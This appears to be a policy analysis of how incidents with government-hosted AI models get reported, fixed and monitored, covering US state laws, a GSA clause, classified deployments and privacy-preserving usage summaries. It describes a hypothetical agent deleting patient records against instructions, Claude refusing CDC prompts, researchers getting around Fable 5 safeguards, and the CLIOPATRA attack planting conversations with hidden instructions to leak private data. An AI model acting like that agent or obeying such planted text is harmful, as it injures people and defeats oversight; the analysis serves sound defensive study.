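The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause's requirements pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. The clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data, so a developer that hands its model to a host and receives no prompts apparently doesn't qualify, even though it developed the model.

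Nvidia had argued for this approach. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment to GSA. That is reasonable for data protection, because a company without the data can't leak it. The argument is weaker when the model itself causes the harm, because the developer may be the only company able to correct the fault, even if it doesn't hold the data.

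Even a developer that counts as a subcontractor might not hear of an incident, because notices under the clause go to the government. The prime contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours, and about a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or performance within seven days. If the agency discovers that the model has failed, none of these notices would go to the developer.

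A contractor might miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting a violation before it knows the violation happened. In June, GSA proposed a deadline for *known* breaches, but the law firm Wiley describes the final deadline as 72 hours from the violation. Wiley's short summary is weak evidence for such a strict reading, however, and the contractor's knowledge may still matter. It is also unconfirmed whether the final clause keeps the proposed duty to report data incidents.

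The clause could even discourage a contractor from informally telling the developer about an incident. It introduces a category called "government usage context" for records of the government's use of a model that reveal how the government works or allow material inferences about its nonpublic activities. An incident report could easily qualify. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a developer could not rely on its standard terms to demand the information.

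### When does a developer know?

In California, the period for reporting an incident starts when the developer "discovers" it, a term the law does not define. In New York, it can start earlier, once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The difference matters most when a developer hears of a possible incident but cannot verify it.

Suppose a contractor's engineer tells a developer that its model, running on a classified network, caused an injury. The account is detailed and credible, but the developer has no logs and the agency will not discuss it. In New York, the tip alone might start the 72-hour reporting period. In California, the developer could argue that receiving an allegation does not count as discovering an incident. Since it may never see better evidence, the 15-day reporting period might never begin.

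Whether an incident must be reported also depends on which company hosts the model. Both laws cover a developer's own models, and DWT notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law. If Google's cloud staff learned of a serious incident with Gemini, Google would probably have to report it, because Google is also the developer. Google would have no such duty if the incident involved Claude, and Anthropic would have none until somebody told it.

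Putting a developer's own staff on the network can help it learn of incidents, but the developer may still be unable to report them. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. If OpenAI's cleared engineers saw an incident inside a classified system, OpenAI might have discovered it in the legal sense. But the engineers could not share classified details with uncleared colleagues, who might be responsible for filing the report.

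### Does any rule make the developer find out?

Neither state law directly requires developers to set up a way to learn of incidents. The closest requirement is that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Violating the framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

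The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, with no exception for those that a government hosts. A state attorney general could therefore ask how a developer plans to identify incidents on systems it cannot see. But neither law sets a minimum standard for that plan. A developer could write in its framework that it relies on its partners to report incidents, and it would still be following the framework if they never reported any.

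Both laws also require developers, whenever they release a frontier model, to publish a way for people to contact them. An agency employee who saw something go wrong could use it to report the problem, but nobody in the agency has to, and doing so without permission might break the agency's disclosure rules.

Members of the public, including engineers at the integrator or host, may also report incidents directly to either state's office, so a state can learn of an incident without hearing from the developer. The offices must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's, and neither law requires them to tell the developer about an incident.

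When Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act, she described an agreement under which a report about a model modified by an outside company could explain the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section of the later bill doesn't contain that provision. It would have made an incomplete report easier to file, but it wouldn't have helped a developer that was unaware of the incident.

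The European rules come closer to requiring developers to look for incidents. Under the AI Act, developers must keep track of incidents, and they can hardly do that without trying to learn about them. The code of practice suggests methods such as checking police and media reports and making it easier for users and companies that build on the model to report problems.

The act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to tell the system's provider immediately about a serious incident. In a four-party arrangement, the provider would often be the integrator, so the developer, one or two companies further up the supply chain, could still not hear of the incident. In 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

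### The reward for not knowing

If a duty to report starts only when a developer learns of an incident, a developer that never learns of it complies fully. A competitor that invests in detecting incidents takes on deadlines, legal costs and possible penalties, so on paper the law favors companies that investigate less.

Developers have a commercial reason not to ask how governments use their models, since asking may anger the customer. The Defense Department, for example, held an Anthropic executive's question about a military use of Claude against the company. What a developer learns by asking may also create a duty to report.

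The legal part of this incentive is fairly weak, however. The reporting rules penalize developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and New York's law preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. A developer that learns of an incident can therefore meet its duty by filing a short confidential report. Filing still carries some risk, because the report might reach the attorney general or lead to a wider investigation.

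Developers also have good reasons to want the information. A fault in one agency's system may affect paying customers elsewhere, and a company that finds it early can avoid a worse failure. Anthropic lost goodwill with customers by requiring 30 days of storage for traffic from its most capable models, a choice that is hard to explain if it preferred not to know.

The incentive probably affects contracts most. A developer that wants incident reports from a government system has to negotiate for them with a host, an integrator and an agency that may all prefer not to share them. If no law requires the reports, the developer's negotiators can trade them for other terms, so it can end up without them even if nobody decided to stay ignorant.

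There are good reasons to start the reporting deadline when the developer learns of an incident. A company can't report what it has never heard of, and a deadline that ran from the incident would penalize the company for others' failure to inform it. Such a deadline would also push developers to demand access to prompts, which agencies have strong legal reasons to refuse. The weakness is that others in the supply chain who know of an incident have no duty to disclose it, so the deadline may never start.

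California is due to publish anonymised, aggregate information about reported incidents from 1 January 2027, and New York a year later. The states must ask on their reporting forms whether an incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but they need not ask who hosted the model or whether the user was a government. The first figures will not settle how much it matters that developers may not learn of incidents, because a low total could mean that few incidents happened or that few developers heard about them.

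### A timeline of one incident

Suppose a federal clinic uses an AI agent to tidy its patient files, and the agent deletes several hundred records even though its instructions forbid deletions. Staff notice the same day (day 0). One deleted record listed a drug allergy, and the patient becomes seriously ill after receiving that drug. The agency tells its integrator on day 3, and the integrator tells the host on day 10. The developer is never told, because nobody is required to tell it.

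Deleted records alone are not a critical safety incident, so neither state law would apply without the injury. The injury might make the case count as loss of control causing bodily injury, but neither law defines loss of control, and a developer could argue that an agent that makes a bad mistake is still under control. The dates below assume that the case counts, that New York's law is in force, and that the integrator is the prime contractor.

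| Step | As it happened | If every link passes the news on within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator learns | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Integrator's notice to the contracting officer is due, under GSA's June draft | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Host learns | Day 10 | Day 6 |
| Developer learns | Never | Day 9 |
| New York report is due | Never | Day 12 |
| California report is due | Never | Day 24 |
| EU report is due under the code, if the EU rules applied | Never | Day 24 |

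The integrator's notice is prompt and nearly useless. By day 6, it tells the agency about something the agency itself reported on day 3.

Most of the improvement comes from requiring the host to notify the developer. If the integrator had still taken until day 10 and only the host had faced a 72-hour deadline, the developer would have known of the incident by day 13. New York's report would then have been due on day 16 and California's on day 28. A faster integrator would bring these dates forward by four days, but without the host's notice there would be no report at all.

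The 72-hour chain has its own weak points. It starts only when somebody notices the problem, so if staff had found the missing records a month later, every report could have come a month later without anyone being in breach. Each company can also pass on only what it knows. The integrator might hear that the agent deleted files but not that a patient fell ill, because medical details are confidential. The developer would then know about a software fault and could start fixing it, but wouldn't know enough to be required to report to either state.

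By day 9, the danger to that patient has passed. But if other clinics use the same agent, the developer may conclude that an imminent risk of serious injury remains. It would then have until day 10 to warn an authority, and that warning could do more good than either state's formal report.

### What happened at the CDC

Developers sometimes hear of problems even when no one is formally required to report them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic learned that the commercial version of Claude had refused some of the CDC's prompts. The court's account does not include the prompts, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases could easily trigger safeguards against biological weapons.

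Anthropic said in a declaration that it worked promptly on a fix once it heard of the refusals, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In an email exchange with the Defense Department that began on 4 December 2025, the company described the problem as "almost resolved", so the fix was not finished before then.

The informal route worked in favourable conditions. Users see a refusal at once, and it stops them from doing their jobs, so they have good reason to complain. They can also complain without anyone at the agency having to admit a mistake. The clinic in the timeline would have had to admit that its agent had harmed a patient.

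A model that helps too readily produces no such complaint, because an employee who gets improper help is satisfied, and so is an agency that has approved a forbidden use. A developer that relies on informal feedback will therefore hear mostly about safeguards that are too strict. If it adjusts its models in response, it will tend to loosen those safeguards, even if other users are getting help that the model should have refused.

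The same bias makes a lack of reported problems hard to interpret. The positive feedback that Anthropic reported from government customers could mean that Claude worked well, or that customers with more serious problems did not report them.

Nor did solving the problem protect Anthropic. Government lawyers referred to the CDC's refusals repeatedly when they defended the decision to exclude the company.

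A refusal would not count as an incident under either state law, so a formal reporting duty would not have alerted Anthropic to the CDC's problem any sooner. But a formal notice would have been dated. The court's account gives no dates for the first refusal or for when Anthropic heard of it, so it is impossible to tell how long the agency waited.

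## Can a safety fix reach a model the developer cannot touch?

A safety fix can reach a model on a classified network, but the developer can only prepare it and hand it over. Someone on the government's side has to let it in and install it. The difficulty depends on the fault, which may require a new model or only a different setting.

### Four ways to correct a fault

The most thorough fix is to replace the model. To change what a model refuses or how it reasons, a developer usually has to train it further and deliver a new file.

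A new classifier takes less work, because the developer can improve it while the model stays the same.

An administrator can also change the model's standing instructions or settings. In the example of the clinic whose AI agent deleted patient files, the instructions already forbade deletions, so adding another might not have helped much. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would have stopped the deletions immediately.

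If none of these fixes is ready, someone can withdraw the model, which ends the danger along with all the useful work.

Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 after the government issued an export-control order. The government had acted because Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a classifier to catch their technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

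Anthropic trained the classifier in less than three weeks, while the order was in force. Fable was back on Amazon Bedrock the day after the order ended, presumably with the new classifier, so a host on a connected network can evidently install a fix quickly.

The table shows who can make each kind of fix. The entries for instructions and settings follow from who controls the software in each deployment.

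| Fix | Commercial cloud | Government region | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | The developer trains it and the host installs it | The same, once the host adds the model to that region | The developer delivers it, the host and the agency test it, and the agency approves it |
| New classifier | Whoever runs the checks, such as Microsoft for OpenAI models on Azure or Anthropic for Claude on Foundry | The host for its own filters, and the agency for any checks it has added | For Claude, presumably the agency or its partners; OpenAI says it can update its own |
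| Instructions or settings | The integrator or the agency | The integrator or the agency | The integrator or the agency, working inside the network |
| Withdrawal | The host or the agency; a developer that doesn't run the service has to ask the host | The host or the agency, possibly at the developer's request | The agency or the host; Anthropic cannot shut Claude down |

### Replacing Claude on a defence network

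Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model that the Defense Department has deployed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated it as undisputed that the model is static, meaning it cannot degrade or change by itself. Suppliers of conventional software can update a program already in use, but to correct a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it.

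A static model does not learn from its users in the way Emil Michael feared in February. He worried that during a mission "the model itself learns what you're trying to do" and stops working, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026). A static model could still refuse a request mid-mission if the wording triggered a restriction from its training, and it would probably keep refusing similar requests until someone reworded them or replaced the model.

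Anthropic cannot adjust the safeguards around a deployed model either. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, says the company cannot operate or access any classifiers or other monitoring systems around such a model. In practice, Anthropic can influence how Claude works for the department only before deployment.

Several organizations therefore have to act before a replacement model goes live. Anthropic trains the model and supplies it to the department or a prime contractor. The cloud provider and the department then run security tests and try the model on simulations of real tasks. If the results are good enough, the department approves the model for operational use and decides when it goes live.

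Testers can use prompts that imitate normal work to check whether the new model can still do that work, but they also need the prompts that triggered the fault to check whether it is gone. If the fault was found on Anthropic's commercial service, Anthropic has those prompts and can send them with the new model. If it was found in classified work, the department has them, and Anthropic may have to correct the fault without being able to reproduce it.

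### How long does approval take?

No public source reports how long these steps take for a new version of Claude. The closest figures are for switching suppliers. In February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that if the department banned Claude, it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back onto its classified networks, and a year or more to replace the capability.

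The work of switching to another supplier's model would include reconfiguring the data that feeds into the model, re-examining how the department shares data with intelligence agencies in real time, and checking that the replacement works as the military expects. A new version of Claude would need that check but probably little of the other work, so approving it should take less time than changing supplier.

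When a government department takes longer to test and approve a fix than the developer takes to prepare it, the government accounts for most of the delay. Suppose the developer needs 18 days, the length of the government's order on Fable, and the department needs 90 days, a guess based on the lowest estimate for changing supplier. The department would then be using a model with a known fault for 108 days, and only a sixth of that time would be due to the developer. If the developer worked twice as fast, it would save nine days.

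Testers could save time by starting earlier. In June, Anthropic promised government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the evaluators. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government up to 30 days' early access to some models, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Both plans concern testing before a wider release, and it is unclear whether the results would count towards approval on a classified network.

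### Why the department might not want a faster channel

The department has a reason to be slow, because it fears that Anthropic could tamper with a new version of Claude before delivering it. Michael warned in his memorandum of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that could add hard-to-detect vulnerabilities.

That fear would have been much more reasonable if Anthropic had been able to send corrections directly into the department's systems. The lack of access that helped Anthropic in the California court also keeps it from fixing a fault quickly.

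A fix can also cause unintended problems. Anthropic was willing to block more harmless coding requests so that it could put Fable back on sale. A military team repairing its own network during an attack might disagree with that tradeoff, particularly if it had no second model to handle the blocked requests.

Refusing or delaying updates also carries risk, because the old version still has its known faults. Outsiders can't type prompts into an air-gapped system, which removes some of the danger. However, an attacker could hide instructions in a document that an analyst later gives to the model, and an employee could try a trick that became public after the department installed its version.

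The department could accept updates to the monitoring program on Claude Gov after light checks, because that program cannot affect the model. A bad update might make the risk scores inaccurate but would not interrupt an operation. The department could keep the full tests for replacement models and for classifiers that can block a request.

### How ordinary patches reach a classified network

Classified networks already run software from outside suppliers. An air-gapped network can't download a patch from the internet, so staff typically download it on a connected system, check the supplier's digital signature and scan for malicious code. They then move the patch across on approved storage media or through a controlled link, and administrators try it on test machines before installing it widely.

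These checks do not remove the risk of sabotage. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The updates carried the company's valid signature, and federal agencies had installed them. As Judge Lin noted, suppliers other than Anthropic could also misuse an update, and the department still installs their patches.

A model file could be delivered by the same route, but it is harder to test than a security patch. A patch often changes a small part of a program, and the supplier can say which part. Retraining can change billions of numbers throughout a model, and testers cannot tell from those numbers how its behaviour will differ, so they have to try the model on a new sample of tasks. A signature would show that the file came from Anthropic, but that would do little to reassure a department that distrusts Anthropic.

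Classifiers are usually trained models too, but they are easier to test than full models because each has a narrow job. Testers can run a classifier on a fixed set of prompts and count how many harmful prompts it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

### Does cloud hosting keep OpenAI's safeguards current?

OpenAI says it keeps "full control" over its safety software on the department's systems and can update its classifiers there.

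Running the model only in the cloud makes updates easier, because the host can replace a classifier on its central servers without tracking down copies on drones or laptops. But a cloud can be air-gapped, as AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions are. OpenAI's ordinary engineers could not send a new classifier directly into such a cloud. Someone would have to bring the file in, and a person with clearance would have to install it.

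OpenAI's cleared engineers may be able to deliver a safety fix. The published contract clauses do not mention updates, so it is unclear whether the department must approve each one first.

If the department tests every classifier before use, OpenAI's safeguards are only as current as the last version that passed, and "full control" means little more than choosing which safeguards to offer. If OpenAI can install updates without approval, it can respond quickly to new dangers, but the department has then given one supplier the kind of access it feared another supplier having. OpenAI's description fits either arrangement. The claim that cloud hosting keeps the safeguards current is plausible but unproven without the approval procedure or a record of past updates.

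### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The case of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, shows how access to a model can end without a remote switch. News reports cited by the California court indicated that the agency had begun deploying an early version of Mythos around April 2026. By June, it was using the latest version, according to Nextgov.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department's letter also required a licence for transferring the models within the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That requirement could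 have affected deliveries to an American agency.

A week later, apparently on 19 June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributed the loss to the export controls, which had forced Anthropic to pull back the release. A US official gave The Economist's defence editor a more specific reason, that the agency's red teams, which test its security by trying to break in, had been authorised to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme for cyber defence. Both explanations could be true if the order suspended the programme's access to Mythos 5 and so ended the red teams' authority to use it.

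The Commerce Department therefore triggered the cut-off, and Anthropic withdrew the model to comply. It is not publicly known who notified the analysts or whether anyone disabled software on the NSA's own computers.

If the analysts had been using Anthropic's own service, they should have lost access to Mythos on 12 June, and a warning a week later would have made little sense. The timing suggests that some of them may have had a separately hosted copy that still worked but that they no longer had permission to use. This is only an inference. The notice could simply have been late, and Defense One relied on two anonymous sources.

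Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic reached into a classified system, so they are consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model. One of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos under prior arrangements.

On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic could release it to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the NSA was one of them. The remaining controls ended four days later.

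The episode suggests that a legal order can end the use of a model even when the developer has no technical access to it. But this order was a slow and crude safety measure. It apparently took a week to reach some users, may have left older versions running, and deprived the agency's red teams of a tool for finding weaknesses in its networks.

An agency can act faster when it controls access itself. After President Trump's February order to stop using Claude, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to stop using it. Blocking a chatbot is quick, but removing a model that other systems depend on can disrupt the work those systems support.

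### What a duty to update could require

A workable law or contract would make the developer responsible until it hands over a safety fix, and the agency responsible from then on. It can't sensibly make a developer responsible for keeping a model safe if the developer cannot touch the model. It also shouldn't force the agency to install whatever the developer sends, because that would give a supplier the control over government systems that the Defense Department fears.

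The developer would first have to give notice of the fault within a fixed time of confirming it. The notice should describe the fault's symptoms and what an administrator can do in the meantime, such as removing an agent's permission to delete files. The developer can send it before a fix exists and without seeing any government data, as long as someone tracks which version each agency runs.

The developer would then have to deliver a fix by a deadline that depends on how dangerous the problem is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack needs and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe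 jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

That scale would need changes for government use. It covers jailbreaks but not dangerous mistakes that a model makes without being jailbroken, and it does not account for the greater harm the same error could do in a military system than in a public chatbot. The deadline should also depend on the kind of fix. A developer might owe an interim measure within days, a new classifier within weeks, and a replacement model after a longer period. The developer should deliver the prompts that reveal the fault along with the fix, so that the agency can check that the fix works.

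In June, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These promises have no fixed deadlines and do not require an agency to respond.

The agency would have to decide by its own deadline whether to install the fix, and record who made the decision and why. It could have good reasons to decline, for example if the fix blocked legitimate work or the fault affected a feature the agency doesn't use. Without that deadline, a fix could wait for months even though nobody had decided against it. A written record would let an inspector general review the decision later, even if secrecy rules kept it from the developer.

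## What could be reported to the developer without exposing government data?

An agency could usually tell a developer that a model has a fault, and often how to reproduce it, without sending the prompt that exposed it. Adding detail makes the report more useful to the developer but also reveals more to any adversary who obtains it. The main adversary is a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the developer's computers, which the government does not protect.

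### Six things that could leave a government system

The table ranks six kinds of information from least to most revealing, using the example of the clinic whose AI agent deleted patient files against instructions.

| What leaves | In the clinic's case | What the developer could do | What an adversary could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something happened | "This model version was involved in an incident" | Ask questions and search its own records for similar cases | The agency uses the model, and something went wrong at about that time |
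| Counts by category | Twelve unauthorised deletions this week | Follow trends and compare model versions | How much of some kinds of work the agency does, and when that changes |
| Risk scores | 0.93 for "unauthorised action", Tuesday, 14:10 | Adjust the classifier's threshold or notice that it has stopped working | Working hours and the subject of single requests |
| Description of the fault | The agent deletes files that look like duplicates, even when told not to | Try to recreate the fault and suggest a temporary setting | What the agency uses the model for, and how to make it fail |
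| Rewritten prompt | Invented patient files that lead to the same deletions | Reproduce the fault, train a fix and test it | The form of the real work, plus a working attack |
| Original text | The clinic's own files and instructions | Investigate fully, including whether a user was at fault | Everything in the text, including patients' names |

The order is only approximate, because disclosing one sentence about a fault in a targeting system could do more damage than disclosing the full text of a leave request.

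Risk scores can reveal something about government work because each one belongs to a single request. A high score from a biological-weapons classifier suggests that somebody in that office was working on the subject. An adversary with a copy of the classifier might also test guesses by running likely prompts through it and looking for an identical score. Rounding the scores and leaving out the time would make both kinds of inference harder. Claude Gov already produces risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, so an agency could start by reporting those.

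A developer needs a description of a problem to start fixing it. If it receives only a notice or a count, it knows the problem exists but has to guess at the cause.

### Harmless items that add up

Reports that an agency approves separately can still reveal classified information when combined. Under NASA's rule, which LegalFix's *§ 1203.302* reproduces, a collection of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal an association that the individual items do not. The association must itself meet the classification standards in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

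Suppose a weekly report shows that one office's translation requests have tripled, and a separate fault report shows that the model misreads Korean engineering drawings. Someone with both reports could guess that the office had recently obtained a large set of such drawings.

Subtraction can also expose a number that an agency meant to hide. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If a report lists 70% as low and 29% as medium but leaves out the smallest group, readers can work out that one conversation was high. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation. But an intelligence agency might need to keep the existence of that one conversation secret.

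The timing of notices can also reveal information. If an agency sends them only when something goes wrong, a burst of notices could coincide with an operation. Reporting on the same day every week, even when there is nothing to report, would avoid this but could delay urgent warnings by up to a week.

The agency therefore needs someone on its staff to keep a list of everything it has sent and check each new item against that list. Combining figures from several agencies would also help, because an adversary could not easily tell which agency caused a change.

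### Keeping the checks inside the government's system

Monitoring inside the government's boundary avoids most of these problems because the prompts and detailed records never leave it. The agency keeps the log and reviews the alerts, as in the customer-held systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have designed. It then decides what to tell the developer.

The developer still has to trust that the classifier is on. An agency could overlook a missing filter as easily as Anthropic did on its own feedback platforms.

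The developer could supply a set of dangerous test prompts, and the agency could run them through the live system each week and report how many the classifier caught. This would reveal almost nothing about government work, but a sudden fall from 95 in 100 to zero would show that the classifier had stopped working. Anthropic reports that a similar check happened by accident when its new classifier for nuclear weapons flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic testers who didn't know it was running.

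Test prompts can show only whether the monitoring works. To learn what users are doing, the developer needs some summary of real use.

### What usage summaries can give away

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes the original design, and the company now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a short description of each remaining group, and in the original design another model grades the descriptions for privacy.

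An agency could run such a tool inside its own system and release only the descriptions and counts. The developer might then learn that several hundred conversations involved an agent changing records without permission, even though nobody had thought to build a classifier for that behavior.

In 2026, Anthropic tested a version of this with three outside research teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and saw only the grouped results. Anthropic's staff first read every group description and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study.

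The company also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. Given two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the published descriptions, they could not identify any user. But they linked one group to a popular open-source program, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the program's text. Anthropic considered this harmless, since many unrelated people use the program. It also thought a private tool was very unlikely to show up, because the studies excluded business customers. An agency could not rely on either reason. Its software might have no outside users, so a few phrases could identify both the software and the agency.

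*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more powerful attacker and found much worse results for privacy. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations placed among 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease by planting 49 similar conversations so that Clio would group them with the target's. The planted text also contained hidden instructions to include the target's private details in the summary.

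When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets. An educated guess without the summaries was right for 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary named a disease, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. Clio's prompts were not designed for Qwen models. When those models ran the copy, the cautious attacker answered for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time.

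Larger collections gave better protection but didn't stop the attack. In a collection of 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease for 2% of targets when the copy ran on Claude models. Annamalai and colleagues also ran the automatic privacy check on 163 group descriptions that had given away a disease. It rejected none and gave more than half of them the top mark.

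Anthropic argues that such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the research question or the dates of the study, and the conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers given access would know the study's design, and that malicious users already send Claude large volumes of conversations.

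On an air-gapped network, the attacker would need an employee's help or a planted document. That makes the attack less likely, but government secrets are worth more effort to steal than an ordinary user's medical history.

Summaries can be inaccurate as well as expose sensitive information. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. For example, if a model is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all of them. An agency could catch these errors more easily because its cleared staff could compare a sample of the summaries with the original conversations before releasing anything.

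### A weekly count with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one record from a published result, whatever else they know.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let D be the list of one week's flagged events, and let D′ be the same list with one event added or removed. A method M for releasing a figure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of lists and every set S of possible results:

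Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The released figure must therefore be almost as likely without any one event as with it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the event as without it, or the reverse. An adversary who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular event had happened could raise that estimate to 62% at most after seeing the figure.

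The usual way to meet this limit is to add random noise to the true count. NIST, the US standards body, explains that the noise must be scaled to the most that one contributor can change the answer. One event changes a count by one, so the government agency can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation, which is √2 times the scale, is about 2.8.

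If an agency flags 40 events in a week, the released figure will be between 34 and 46 about 95% of the time. If the true count rises to 60 the next week, the developer will almost certainly see a large increase. Even without added noise, a count of about 40 would typically vary by about six from week to week by chance, so the noise makes the figure only slightly less useful to the developer.

If there was only one event in a week, the released figure will usually be between −5 and 7, compared with −6 and 6 for a week with no events. If the developer investigated only figures above 6.5, weeks with no events would cause about one false alarm a year, but the developer would notice a week with a single event only about 3% of the time.

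A different kind of noise could not solve this problem. Any method with ε = 0.5 that raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with one event is silent in the other 10%. By the definition, it can then be silent in at most 16.5% of weeks with no events, so it would raise a false alarm in at least 83% of them.

Statistics of this kind can therefore show a developer trends, such as a new model version that triggers more alerts than the previous one. A rare, serious incident needs an individual report, because a method that hides every individual event would hide that incident too.

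### What the guarantee leaves out

The noise in the example protects only one event, but an employee or an operation might cause several. Damien Desfontaines explains on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, that if one person can contribute five events, the noise must be five times as large. In the example, the standard deviation would rise to about 14, and a true count of 40 could appear as 10 or 70.

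Repeated reports weaken the protection further because privacy losses add up across releases about the same data, according to slides from NIST. A single event appears in only one week's count, so later reports do not expose it again. But if an operation caused one flag a week for ten weeks, its total ε would be 5, and the limit would rise from 1.65 to about 148. The agency would have to decide in advance what it wants to protect and for how long. It could check its plan against NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

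Differential privacy is also designed to preserve trends, such as a rise from 40 to 60, even when the trend is secret. Reporting over longer periods and combining totals from several agencies would hide such changes better, but the developer would learn of problems later.

Giving written summaries the same guarantee is much harder. Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to do this by adding noise when it groups conversations and when it picks keywords for each group. A model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. Using a public collection of chatbot conversations, they checked how many topics from a non-private version also appeared in Urania's results.

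| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Share of topics that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting protects privacy much less than the weekly count does. Its total ε is at least 4, including the 1 used to hide the size of each group. At that setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The remaining summaries read well, and a model preferred them to the non-private ones in 64% of comparisons. But a developer looking for an unusual fault needs the small topics, and many of those had probably disappeared.

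The guarantee does make attacks harder. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. Both settings give very weak privacy guarantees, and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison with Clio.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a later method in which the system first releases differentially private statistics. A model then puts these statistics into words without access to the conversations, so it cannot leak their contents at that step. Like Urania, the method has difficulty with users who contribute many conversations, because one such user can affect several of the statistics.

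### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Someone still has to run the program that reads the prompts and adds the noise. Confidential computing lets a computer's operator run that program without access to the data it reads. The processor encrypts the program's memory and produces an attestation, a signed record of which code is running. The owner of the data can withhold the decryption key until the attestation matches approved code.

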